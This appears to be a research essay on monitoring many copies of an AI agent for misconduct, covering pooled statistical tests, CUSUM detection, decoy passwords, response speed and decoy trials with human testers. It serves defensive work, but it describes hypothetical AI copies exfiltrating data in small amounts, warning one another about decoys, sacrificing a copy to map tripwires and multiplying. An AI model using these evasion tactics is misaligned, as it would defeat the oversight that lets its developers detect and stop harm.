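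The law also depends on the setting. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that it isn't universal and cites models in which the hidden amount grows in direct proportion to N. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) builds on a more recent study of photographs, in which the hidden amount grew as about N^0.85 because the detector hardly responded to some photographs. For a company, the counterpart of those photographs would be a group of copies that its monitors barely cover, and pooling can't make up for data that nobody collects.

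### When only a few copies misbehave

A test of the total works poorly when most copies behave well. Suppose 16 of the 1,000 copies each send 50 extra megabytes, or 2.5 standard deviations of a single copy's traffic. Together they send 800 extra megabytes, which shifts the total by only 1.3 of its own standard deviations, so the test has a 3% chance of firing.

The per-copy thresholds work better here. Each of the 16 misbehaving copies has a 28% chance of crossing its threshold, so the company can expect four or five real alarms on top of the usual false one. Staff who consider each alarm separately might dismiss them all, but the number of alarms is also evidence. Six or more alarms occur on 47% of days when 16 copies misbehave, compared with fewer than one day in 1,000 when every copy behaves. Counting alarms is therefore also a pooled test, and in this case it works much better than adding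 up the data.

The statistician John Tukey described this kind of test in class notes from 1976. In his story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 out of 250 experimental tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey called the comparison higher criticism. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended it to a range of thresholds. Let F(α) be the share of copies that cross a threshold with false-alarm rate α. Their test computes

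√N × (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

for every α up to some limit and uses the largest value. The company doesn't have to know in advance how many copies misbehave or by how much.

They also give a boundary between misconduct that a test can detect and misconduct that no test can. Write the share of misbehaving copies as N^(−β), so that β = 1/2 means √N copies and β = 1 means a single copy. Write the shift of each misbehaving copy as √(2r ln N) standard deviations. As N grows without limit, detection becomes certain if r is greater than

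- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

and impossible if r is smaller. When β is 3/4 or more, which for 1,000 copies means at most five or six misbehaving ones, looking only at the most extreme copy reaches the same boundary as higher criticism. With more misbehaving copies than that, higher criticism can detect smaller shifts. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits Ingster with finding the boundary first.

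Sixteen copies in 1,000 correspond to β ≈ 0.6. The boundary is then r = 0.1, a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, or 23 megabytes per copy. But a company with only 1,000 copies would struggle to detect a shift that small. According to the theory, the most informative threshold is at twice the shift, about 2.35 standard deviations above average. If all copies behave, an average of about 9.4 cross it each day. If 16 misbehave, about 11.2 do. The number varies by about three from day to day anyway, so the increase would be lost in ordinary variation. In the earlier example, the 16 copies had to shift by 2.5 standard deviations, about twice the boundary value, before a count of alarms detected them on half of all days.

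Donoho and Jin note that cases close to the boundary can require enormous samples. Their simulation used a million observations, 1,000 of them shifted by about two standard deviations. For one combination that is detectable in theory (β = 0.5 and r = 0.05), the expected signal by their figures is slightly below the level that chance alone produces, even with ten billion observations. They left open whether the theory describes small samples adequately. The boundary is useful to a developer mainly for identifying the kinds of misconduct that even a very large group of copies would not reveal.

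It also assumes that misbehaving copies have a higher average but the same spread as the rest. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that a different spread can change the boundary considerably. Misbehaving copies might well be more erratic too, so a developer shouldn't rely on the exact values.

### Which copies belong together

A pooled test works only if the company puts the right copies in the pool. Suppose 1,000 copies each send 2 extra megabytes, but the company pools them with 9,000 copies that behave. The excess is still 2,000 megabytes, but the standard deviation of the total rises from 632 to 2,000 megabytes, and the chance of an alarm falls from 53% to 2%. Pools that are too small also make an alarm less likely. If the company divides the 1,000 copies into ten teams and tests each team separately, each test has a 2% chance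 of raising an alarm, and the chance that at least one does is 17%.

A developer that runs all the copies itself can label each one with its model, its task and the person who started it, then test several groupings, though each additional grouping adds false alarms. Linking copies is harder when customers run them, because one customer may use several accounts. Most experiments on pooled monitoring of AI agents concern this second situation, with people dividing a harmful task among many sessions that each look innocent. People direct the misconduct in these experiments, but detecting it is much the same problem as detecting copies that misbehave on their own initiative.

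In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) link sessions by user ID. Experts first list the components that each type of harm requires. The system records which of these components a user has obtained in any session and raises an alarm when the user has a large enough fraction of them. Harmless sessions can't dilute this record as they would an average, because the system never removes a component. This could also be a weakness, since a busy, honest user might slowly collect the same components for unrelated reasons. Isak and Dressman also assume that nobody spreads activity over several accounts.

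In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reviews the whole group. They tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks hidden in harmless traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks, while the one that judged conversations separately caught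 75% at a similar false-alarm rate.

The improvement is useful but modest, and Brown and colleagues report that it shrinks as harmless traffic becomes very large. When they had people attack the system for two months, related requests sometimes ended up in different groups, which delayed the review, so they began comparing each new request with several groups instead of one.

Collecting all the records in one place isn't enough to detect misconduct spread across them. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a language model the complete log of many sessions and asked it to find attacks. Its detection rate was about half as high on cases rewritten to make the attack harder to see within any single session as on an easier set. The rate fell by about as much for a model that saw one session at a time. The logs fitted easily within the amount of text the model could read,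 so the problem was picking out a few relevant messages among many. A third system gave the same model only the 50 most suspicious fragments, and it was the only one of the three that still worked on the harder set. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from a single company, but it suggests that a developer has to decide what to pool as well as whose activity to pool.

### When normal behavior changes

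A pooled test detects tiny deviations from normal, whatever their cause. If a software update makes each copy send 2 extra megabytes of log files a day, the company's test fires on 53% of days, just as it does for 2 megabytes of confidential data. Larger groups make the test more sensitive to harmless changes too. With a million copies, a harmless change of 0.1 megabytes per copy would set off the alarm on 97% of days.

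Ker found the same problem in photographs. The detector's average error was close to zero on his main set but nearly 30 times as large on some other kinds of photograph. Earlier researchers, who examined photographs one at a time, could ignore an error that small, but in a pooled test it would cause a great many false alarms.

Retraining the detector on the right kind of photograph solved the problem, but investigators may not know which kind they have. Ker saw two alternatives. Investigators can allow for the largest innocent error they consider possible, but then they can't detect anything smaller. Or they can estimate the normal level from the collection itself, which still reveals a few unusual photographs but misses a small change that affects all of them. For AI copies, the second method would fail if a shared flaw shifted every copy equally.

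Pooling can still help a detector that has imperfect knowledge of normal behavior. Ker (2010) showed in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* that, under suitable definitions, a parallel to the square root law holds for such a detector. That result is reassuring only if the company's uncertainty resembles the kind in the model.

Ordinary activity can also rise and fall in step. All the copies may be busier on Mondays, or slower when a shared server has problems. If ρ is the correlation between the ordinary activity of any two copies, the standard deviation of the total is

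σ√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of 0.01 between copies raises the noise in the total from 632 megabytes, its value when copies are independent, to about 2,100. The chance of detecting 2 extra megabytes per copy falls from 53% to below 2%, and adding more copies barely improves it. The square-root law no longer holds, because the noise in the total and the amount that can stay hidden both grow almost in proportion to N.

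A company can remove some of these shared swings by comparing the copies with a control group that does similar work on the same day, such as copies of an older model. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the variation they share. The control group must not share the misconduct, but two versions of a model that share much of their training might.

### The price in false alarms

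Making a detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, which matter most when misconduct is rare. Suppose a developer reviews 100,000 runs, ten of which involve misconduct. A detector that flags 99% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones would raise about ten real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

Many people expect a figure near 99%, because they overlook how rare the bad runs are. This error is the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem gives the correct share of real alarms as

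bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of bad runs, h is the chance that a bad run triggers the detector, and f is the false-alarm rate. Increasing h from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference in the example. Reducing f from 1% to 0.01% makes half of the alarms real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to computer security. He considered a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two break-ins. Even if a detector recognized all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day, a third of its total. Axelsson therefore argued that the false-alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness more than the detection rate does. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations and other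 industrial plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

Staff time limits how many false alarms a developer can tolerate. If a team can investigate 20 a day and the developer has 100,000 runs a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.02%. For the data thresholds described earlier, the limit then has to be about 71 megabytes above average, rising to 82 megabytes if the same team covers a million runs. Adding copies therefore lets each one misbehave more without triggering an alarm. By comparison, Brown and colleagues' monitor, with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, would wrongly refuse something in about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations.

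Acting on every alarm therefore wastes a lot of effort on false ones, but ignoring alarms defeats their purpose. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. A simple alternative is to wait for a second alarm from the same run, as Mehrani and colleagues did with decoys. If the two alarms were independent, this would raise the share of real ones in the example from 1% to about 50%. Often they won't be, because an unusual but legitimate task that sets off one alarm is likely to set off another.

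### Why decoys usually do better

The share of alarms that are real depends on the ratio of h to f, which is how many times more likely a bad run is to cause an alarm than a good one. The detector with 99% hits and 1% false alarms has a ratio of 99. A decoy can have a far higher ratio even if most misbehaving copies miss it, because honest copies have no reason to touch it. The table compares the detectors on the same 100,000 runs, using assumed rates for the decoys.

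| Detector | Bad runs that trigger it | Good runs that trigger it | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive threshold | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Decoy that honest copies rarely touch | 5% | 0.001% | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Decoy that honest copies sometimes touch | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |

A threshold can't easily match the second row, because it measures things that honest copies also do, such as sending data and making requests. Some legitimate tasks require a lot of both. If the developer raises the limit so that those tasks don't trigger it, most small misconduct won't trigger it either.

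In the third row, one good run in every 1,000 touches the decoy by accident, which is enough to make the decoy's alarms less reliable than the threshold's. In Mehrani and colleagues' example, the ratio was only five. At that ratio, if one run in 10,000 were bad, as in the table, only about one in 2,000 alarms triggered by a single touch would be real.

AI agents may touch decoys innocently more often than people do, because an agent can open every file in a project when a person would open three. An agent may read a file containing a fake password during an ordinary search, but trying to log in with that password is much harder to explain. The developer can reduce false alarms by responding only to login attempts, but it then won't detect copies that read the password and don't use it.

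False alarms from decoys can also arrive together. If an engineer tells 1,000 copies to test old passwords, that one instruction can produce 1,000 alarms. Counting the alarms would be misleading, because the copies didn't act independently. Staff can group alarms by the instruction that led to them. They can also register such jobs in advance and exempt them, but the exemption would also cover any misconduct during those jobs.

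Even a decoy that honest copies almost never touch can miss all the misconduct in the table. If the ten bad runs are independent, there is a 60% chance that none of them touches it.

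## How fast an alarm must be answered when copies warn one another

A detector that misses misconduct at first may still catch it later, but the copies go on doing harm in the meantime. The total harm depends on how fast evidence builds up and how long staff take to act on it, and warnings between copies can affect both.

### How fast evidence builds up

A daily threshold on outgoing data has no memory. A copy that comes close to its limit ten days in a row looks no worse on the tenth day than on the first. Factory inspectors had the same problem with early quality-control charts, which compared each measurement with fixed limits and were slow to reveal small changes. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe the remedy proposed by the statistician E. S. Page, a running total called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each observation x, the detector updates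 its total W:

new W = max(0, old W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

Here f₁(x) is the probability of the observation if misconduct is going on, and f₀(x) is its probability if everything is normal. Normal observations lower the total on average, and misconduct raises it until it reaches the alarm limit. Without the reset at zero, months of good behavior would push the total far below zero, and misconduct would have to make up that difference before it could trigger the alarm.

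Let D be the average amount that one observation adds to the evidence once misconduct has begun. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains how he measured the performance of such detectors in 1971. He took the average time γ between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change, in the worst case. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

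ln γ / D

observations, and Page's method achieves it.

For normally distributed data, a shift of δ standard deviations gives D = δ²/2. For the copies that each send 2 extra megabytes a day, δ is 0.1. If the company accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of about 1,400 days for a single copy. Pooling N independent copies multiplies D by N, so the delay falls to 14 days with 100 copies and 1.4 days with 1,000. The formula is only approximate when false alarms are this frequent, and the real CUSUM delay for 100 copies is closer to 10 days. A company that tested each day's total for 100 copies separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would wait 55 days on average.

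Reducing false alarms adds little time because the formula contains the logarithm of γ. With 100 copies, making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five days.

Researchers have begun to use the method on language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to agents as they work. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies it to networks of agents and automatically adjusts the alarm limit to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to find the point where a model starts making things up. The paper estimates that each token, or word fragment, after that point adds about 3.5 to the evidence on average, so even an ideal detector would need about 1.3 tokens to detect the change at the false-alarm rate it considers.

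As with daily tests, the best detector depends on how many copies misbehave. In *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016) simulated 100 independent data streams, some of which shifted by one standard deviation. They kept a running total for each stream and set every alarm rule to average one false alarm per 5,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps until the alarm.

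| Alarm rule | 1 stream shifts | 10 streams shift | 100 streams shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one total is too high | 23.3 | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| The sum of all totals is too high | 52.1 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| The sum is too high, counting only the part of each total above a fixed level | 25.2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |

The last rule suits a developer who doesn't know how many copies to expect, because it filters out most of the noise from well-behaved copies. All these delays depend on the assumption that the streams vary independently. Liu and colleagues suggest modeling any shared pattern first and monitoring what remains, but that works only for patterns the developer knows about.

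The same scheme works for decoys, such as the one that 5% of bad runs touch but only 0.001% of good ones. A touch is 5,000 times as likely in a bad run, so it adds ln 5,000, or 8.5, to the total. A developer that accepts one false alarm per 1,000 runs can set the alarm limit at ln 1,000, or 6.9, so a single touch triggers it. If 0.1% of good runs touch the decoy, each touch adds only 3.9 and the alarm takes two. Assuming that misconduct affects all runs once it starts, every run without a touch subtracts about 0.05, so the second touch has to come within about 18 runs of the first.

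### Harm before the copies stop

With a decoy that honest copies almost never touch, the detection latency is simply the wait for the first hit. Suppose N copies misbehave independently. Each does r units of harm an hour and hits a tripwire at a rate of λ per hour. Together they hit tripwires at a rate of Nλ, so the first hit comes after 1/(Nλ) hours on average. Until then they do Nr units of harm an hour, which adds up to

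Nr × 1/(Nλ) = r/λ

The number of copies doesn't change the average harm done before the alarm goes off, because a larger group does harm faster but also sets off the alarm sooner. For example, if some passwords are decoys, the copies will together try the same average number of real ones before the first decoy, however many copies there are.

After the alarm, nothing cancels. If the response latency is τ hours, all N copies continue for that long and do another Nrτ units of harm. The expected total is

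r/λ + Nrτ

The table uses r = 1, λ = 0.01 and a response latency of half an hour.

| Misbehaving copies | Average wait for the first hit | Harm before the alarm | Harm after the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 200 | 30 minutes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 36 seconds | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

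The harm before the alarm equals the harm after it when N = 1/(λτ), which is 200 copies here. The company gains more from adding decoys when it runs fewer copies than that, and more from responding faster when it runs more. With 1,000 copies, doubling the hit rate reduces the total harm from 600 units to 550, while halving the response time reduces it to 350. To keep the harm after the alarm at 100 units with 10,000 copies, the company would have to stop them all within 36 seconds, which is too soon to wait for a person to read the alert.

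The copies do 100 units of harm before the alarm on average, but there is a 5% chance that they do more than 300. The average also rises if the copies share a tendency to avoid the decoy. Suppose λ is 0.019 in half of all situations and 0.001 in the other half, so it still averages 0.01. The expected harm before the alarm is then about 526 units, because the copies do nearly all of it in the situations where they seldom touch decoys. If there are situations in which no copy ever touches the decoy, the formula has no finite answer.

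### When harm has a threshold

Harm doesn't always grow steadily. A stolen file may be useless until it is complete. Suppose the copies cause no damage until they have done 1,000 units of work between them, and then cause all of it at once. If H is the amount of work required, the chance that they finish before the shutdown is

exp(Nλτ − λH/r)

as long as H is more than Nrτ. Otherwise they are certain to finish, because they can do all the work during the response alone. With the numbers from the table, a single copy has about a 0.005% chance of finishing. The chance is 0.7% for 1,000 copies, 8% for 1,500 and 100% for 2,000. If the company cut its response latency from 30 minutes to 6, the chance for 2,000 copies would fall to 0.03%. A modest delay can therefore turn a nearly harmless incident into a certain loss, which the average harm doesn't reveal.

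If the copies can't divide the work, running more of them helps the defender. Suppose the damage requires ten hours of work that a single copy must do in sequence. A lone copy has a 91% chance of finishing before the shutdown. If 100 copies attempt the same work at once, the chance that any of them finishes is below 0.01%, because one of them almost certainly sets off an alarm early enough to stop them all.

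### When the shutdown is partial or mistaken

A complete list of running copies is as important as a fast alarm, because a shutdown may miss some copies. If it reaches 980 of the 1,000 and staff take a day to find the rest, the remaining 20 do 480 units of harm, almost as much as all 1,000 did during the half-hour response. If those 20 can start new copies and their number doubles every hour, there will be 1,000 again in less than six hours.

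Stopping only the copy that touched the decoy lets each of the 1,000 copies continue until it sets off its own alarm. Together they do about 100,500 units of harm instead of 600.

Pausing every copy automatically while staff investigate works well for small groups. Suppose each copy sets off a false alarm once in 100 days of work, and staff need 28 minutes to clear it. A group of 200 copies would be paused about 4% of the time, a group of 1,000 about 16%, and a group of 5,000 about 49%. Larger groups therefore need a lower rate of false alarms per copy, even though they also have a greater need for automatic responses.

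An automatic response also gives anyone who can set off the alarm a way to stop everything. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) discusses this risk for fake passwords that a website stores next to each user's real one. If one login with a fake password forced every user to choose a new password, an attacker could disrupt the site by guessing a single fake. But if staff routinely dismissed such logins, a real thief could go unnoticed. One solution is to choose a few fakes from a large set of possibilities. With 19 fakes among 1,000 possible variants of the real password, someone who knows only the real one has about a 2% chance of guessing a fake. A developer of AI agents can likewise make its fake passwords long and random, so that a copy is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

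### What a warning can change

A warning is any information in a shared channel that leads other copies to avoid a tripwire, even an innocent note that a password doesn't work. If every copy is stopped after the first hit, a warning comes too late to affect detection because the alarm has already gone off. At most, the warned copies might behave differently before they are stopped, for example by working faster or deleting records, which is another reason to respond quickly.

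Warnings matter a great deal when staff miss or doubt the alarm. Suppose staff recognize only one genuine hit in three as misconduct. Without warnings, other copies keep touching the decoys, and if staff judge each hit afresh, they act on the third hit on average. The expected harm before they act rises to 300 units, but they do act eventually. If each hit instead warns every other copy away from that decoy, there is a 67% chance that staff never act with one decoy. With five decoys, the chance falls to (2/3)⁵, or 13%, but hits come more slowly as the copies learn to avoid more decoys. If the copies are equally likely to touch each decoy, the average wait for a hit on the last one is five times the wait for the first hit.

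Waiting for a second touch before acting is also risky, because copies that have been warned may avoid the tripwire. A developer that wants confirmation should start investigating at the first touch and look for other evidence, such as what the copy did just before it.

A copy that recognizes a decoy without touching it can warn the others before any alarm. Suppose each copy touches the decoy at rate λ and recognizes it at rate μ, and the first copy to recognize it instantly warns all the others. Whichever happens first in the group decides the outcome, so the chance of detection is

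λ / (λ + μ)

The number of copies again makes no difference, but this time that hurts the defender. If copies recognize the decoy nine times as often as they touch it, the chance of detection is 10%, whether there are ten copies or a million. Without a shared channel, at least one of a thousand independent copies would almost certainly touch it. Five decoys raise the 10% chance to 41% if the copies recognize each one independently.

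In practice, warnings take time to spread, and copies can still touch the decoy before they read them. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a hit rate of 0.01 per hour for this decoy. A six-minute delay between the first copy recognizing the decoy and the others learning of it raises the chance of detection from 10% to 67%. An hour's delay makes detection nearly certain. Developers can create such a delay by holding back notes between copies until a monitor has checked them, though this also slows legitimate work. How soon copies actually read and reuse each other's notes has to be measured.

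The developer can also detect misconduct in the shared channel. A note that contains a fake password shows that some copy has found it, so an automatic search for the password would alert the developer. The search would miss a warning that describes the decoy without quoting the password, but a model that reads the notes might still notice it.

The group can also sacrifice one copy to inform the rest. If 1,000 copies try all 100 of the company's passwords and staff stop only the copies that touch one of the five decoys, the group loses at most five copies and learns which 95 passwords work. A human intruder who sets off an alarm may lose everything, but losing one copy does little to a group that can continue its work. This tactic works only if the response is limited to the copy that was caught.

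Even a copy's disappearance can serve as a warning if the others notice that it vanished right after using a certain password. Juels and Rivest allow for a silent alarm, in which the login appears to succeed while an administrator receives an alert, and mention sending the user to a honeypot. A copy that doesn't notice the alarm can't warn the others about it. But silence helps only if staff use the time well. With 1,000 copies misbehaving in the earlier example, every half hour of observation adds another 500 units of harm.

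### The same decoys for every copy, or different ones

A developer can give every copy the same decoys or give each copy its own. Shared decoys take less work to set up and suit shared files, but one warning can reveal them to the whole group. If each copy has its own decoys, a note that a certain password is fake doesn't help the others, because they have never seen that password.

Password researchers know well that an attacker can expose decoys by comparing lists. In the scheme by Juels and Rivest, a website stores 20 scrambled passwords for each user, 19 of them fake. A separate, well-protected server stores only the position of the real one. If all 20 look equally plausible, a thief who steals and unscrambles the list has at most a 5% chance of picking the real password. But many people use the same password on several sites. If two sites store that password among different fakes, a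 thief with both lists can find it by looking for the entry that appears on both.

AI copies could make the same comparison by accident. If each copy's folder holds the real database password and a different set of fakes, any shared log that lists two folders' contents reveals the real password, because it is the only one in both. Giving every copy the same fakes would prevent this, but then a warning from one copy would apply to all of them again.

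A developer can avoid this problem by varying the real secret as well. Juels and Rivest recommend that each site add its own random digits to the user's password, so that the real passwords differ from site to site. A developer can similarly give each copy its own working password in addition to its own fakes. Two copies that compare their lists then find no password in common. The developer can also cancel one copy's password without affecting the others, but has to manage thousands of real passwords.

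Operating systems offer a second precedent. A memory canary is a small tripwire: a secret value that a program places in its memory next to data an attacker might want to overwrite. If the value changes, the program stops. *DynaGuard* (Petsios, Kemerlis and colleagues, 2015) studied servers that handle requests by starting many child processes, each with an exact copy of the parent's memory and therefore the same canary. A wrong guess stops only one child, and the attacker can use what it revealed against the next, just as one AI copy can be sacrificed to inform the others.

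DynaGuard gives every new process a fresh canary, so an attacker can't use what it learns from one process against another. The version built into the compiler, the software that turns source code into a program, slowed programs by 1.2% on average. A new process inherits old canaries throughout its memory, and if the system changes the reference value without replacing them, the process sets off the alarm even though nobody has attacked it. DynaGuard therefore records where every canary is and replaces them all together. A developer that creates new decoy passwords for each AI copy needs equally good records, or its staff may lose track of which passwords are real.

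Replacing decoys doesn't help if one copy can warn the others about the whole type. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) reports that simply generated fake passwords, such as random strings, often fail because attackers can train models on leaked passwords to recognize them. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) describes how an attacker who knows a person's passwords on other sites can look for the entry that resembles them. An AI copy that knows how the company usually names its real passwords would have a similar advantage. Changing the decoys' values only defeats warnings about specific values, so the company would also have to change how decoys look and where they appear.

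### What worm simulations add

The harm formula assumes that the number of misbehaving copies stays fixed. Research on computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, shows how much faster defenders have to be if it grows. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated a worm like Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. In their model, the infected share i of vulnerable machines grows at the rate

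di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where β is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per unit of time. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, it found one roughly every 20 minutes.

One defense against a computer worm is to block each infected machine by its address. Another is to filter out the worm itself, using a pattern in its code, wherever it comes from. In simulations, the aim was to keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95% of outbreaks. Blocking worked only if each machine was blocked less than 20 minutes after infection. An infected machine needed about that long to find a victim, so a machine blocked sooner infected fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak died out. Filtering worked with a reaction time of up to two hours, because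 one detection was enough to stop every infected machine from spreading the worm.

Faster worms left much less time. At 100 attempts per second, keeping infections to 10% required blocking each machine within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. These reaction times include both detection latency and response latency.

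These results assumed that every machine took part in the defense. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering at the borders of 75% of customer networks let the original worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%. The top 100 providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm making 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18% of machines, even if the filters reacted in under a second. When filters leave a small share of routes open, the worm spreads more slowly but still exponentially, and a fast one can reach many machines within a day.

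The advantage of filtering carries over well to AI agents. Code-Red could spread because all its victims had the same flaw, and copies of a model likewise have the same weights. Stopping all copies after an alarm from one resembles filtering, while stopping them one by one resembles blocking individual machines and has to be done much faster.

The number of misbehaving copies can also grow exponentially if copies can start new ones, or if they adopt an unauthorized shortcut after reading about it in a shared log. Ordinarily, the developer decides how many copies run, and a misbehaving copy doesn't create others. Suppose ten of 1,000 copies are misbehaving when the alarm goes off, and that number doubles every ten minutes. After half an hour, 80 would be misbehaving, and without a shutdown, nearly all 1,000 would be in under two hours. Copies that read the same log don't need to search for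 one another, unlike the worm, which searched for victims at random and usually reached no vulnerable machine.

Coverage should be easier for a developer to achieve than it was for internet providers. Moore and colleagues had to consider thousands of independently run networks, while a company that runs every copy on its own machines can in principle stop all the copies with one command. That advantage disappears when customers run the model on their own computers, or when a copy has moved to a machine the developer doesn't control.

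Filtering also depended on the worm's code staying the same. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its code with each infection, defenders could need a separate pattern for every infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blocking machines one at a time. AI copies can easily vary their wording and methods, so a filter for one action may miss the next. Shutting down every copy of the model avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on what each copy is doing.

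## Trials of decoys with human intruders and with AI agents

The number of decoys a developer needs depends on how often a single intruder touches a decoy and how often it recognizes a decoy before touching it. Researchers can't derive these rates from a formula, but they have measured both in trials with people and, more recently, with language models.

### Professional testers on a network half full of decoys

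Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the design of a 2017 trial with more than 130 of these professionals. Each tester spent a day attacking a separate, identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered network scans much as real machines do but resisted every attack. They also told about half of the testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it contained decoys.

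*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 123 of the testers. All 60 who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before they reported a successful attack on a real machine. The alarm fired whenever a decoy received any data, and a tester who scans a whole network contacts every machine on it. The apparent hit probability of 100% therefore may not apply to a much smaller target, such as a fake password in one file among thousands.

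The closest thing in the trial to using a fake password was trying to log in to a decoy. Of the testers who faced decoys, 22 of the 30 who had no warning tried this, compared with 11 of the 30 who were warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers made less progress and reached the login stage less often. They don't think these testers were avoiding decoys, because the testers kept setting off other decoy alarms all day. A defender whose only alarm was on decoy logins would have caught half as many warned intruders as unwarned ones.

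On most other measures, the warning made testers easier to catch. Warned testers set off their first alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers. They also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys and set off about 60% more alarms in total. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the vague warning prompted people to look for the deception. Only one tester correctly identified any decoy, but that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys and reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

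The conditions may have encouraged the testers to be reckless. The network had no human defenders, and nothing happened to a tester who set off an alarm. They also had only one day, while more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer. A patient intruder with something to lose might have touched fewer decoys. But the decoys were crude, and better ones might have fooled more people for longer.

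### A vague warning and a user guide

An earlier case study suggests that the content of a warning matters more than whether one is given. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes how the same team of three testers attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart, with different information each time.

| Exercise | What the team knew | What happened |
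|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about decoys | 83% of its attacks went to decoys, which made up 19% of the machines |
| 2 | Decoys were present | It grew more cautious but still couldn't identify or avoid them |
| 3 | Decoys were present (untrue) | It labeled real machines as decoys and never concluded that there were none |
| 4 | The decoy system's user guide and marketing material | It still found decoys hard to identify but avoided setting off alarms |

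In the first exercise, the decoys drew more than four times as many attacks as they would have if the team had picked targets at random. The team attacked whatever looked most vulnerable, and when attacks failed, its members blamed their typing or their tools. The share of targets that are decoys can therefore underestimate or overestimate the chance that an attacker hits one.

The user guide changed the outcome of the fourth exercise because it explained what triggered an alarm. Avoiding those triggers forced the team back to slower methods, which Ferguson-Walter counts as a partial success for the defender. The evidence is weak because the exercise involved three people and no control group, and the team had learned from each earlier exercise. But it agrees with the larger trial. Knowing that decoys existed somewhere did little to help intruders avoid them, while knowing how the alarm worked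 helped a great deal.

AI copies could come across either kind of information. A note in a shared log saying "some of these passwords may be fake" is like the vague warning, and might even lead copies to test more passwords. A design document for the company's tripwires, left where agents can read it, is like the user guide.

### Marking traps on paper

Trials on real networks are expensive, so Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues used a questionnaire in *Honeyquest* (2024). They showed people 174 short texts of the kind an intruder would see, such as a list of files or the header of a web server's reply. Some texts contained a trap, some a real weakness and some neither. Participants marked the lines they would attack and the lines they would avoid as possible traps.

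The results come from 47 people, most of them security professionals, who gave 3,669 answers. They marked the trap for attack in 37% of cases and recognized it in 15%. In most of the rest they left it unmarked. They also reported traps in 9% of their answers to texts with neither a trap nor a weakness.

People attacked an obvious bait file named "passwords.txt" about as often as other tempting items, but recognized it as a trap far more often than average. Traps that took more thought to notice, such as a subtle flaw in how a website handles requests, caught few people because few saw anything to attack. Kahlhofer and colleagues conclude that the best bait is neither too obvious nor too well hidden.

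Traps also distracted people from real weaknesses. Participants were about 22% less likely to mark a real weakness when the researchers added a trap to the same text. That result is based on only five types of trap.

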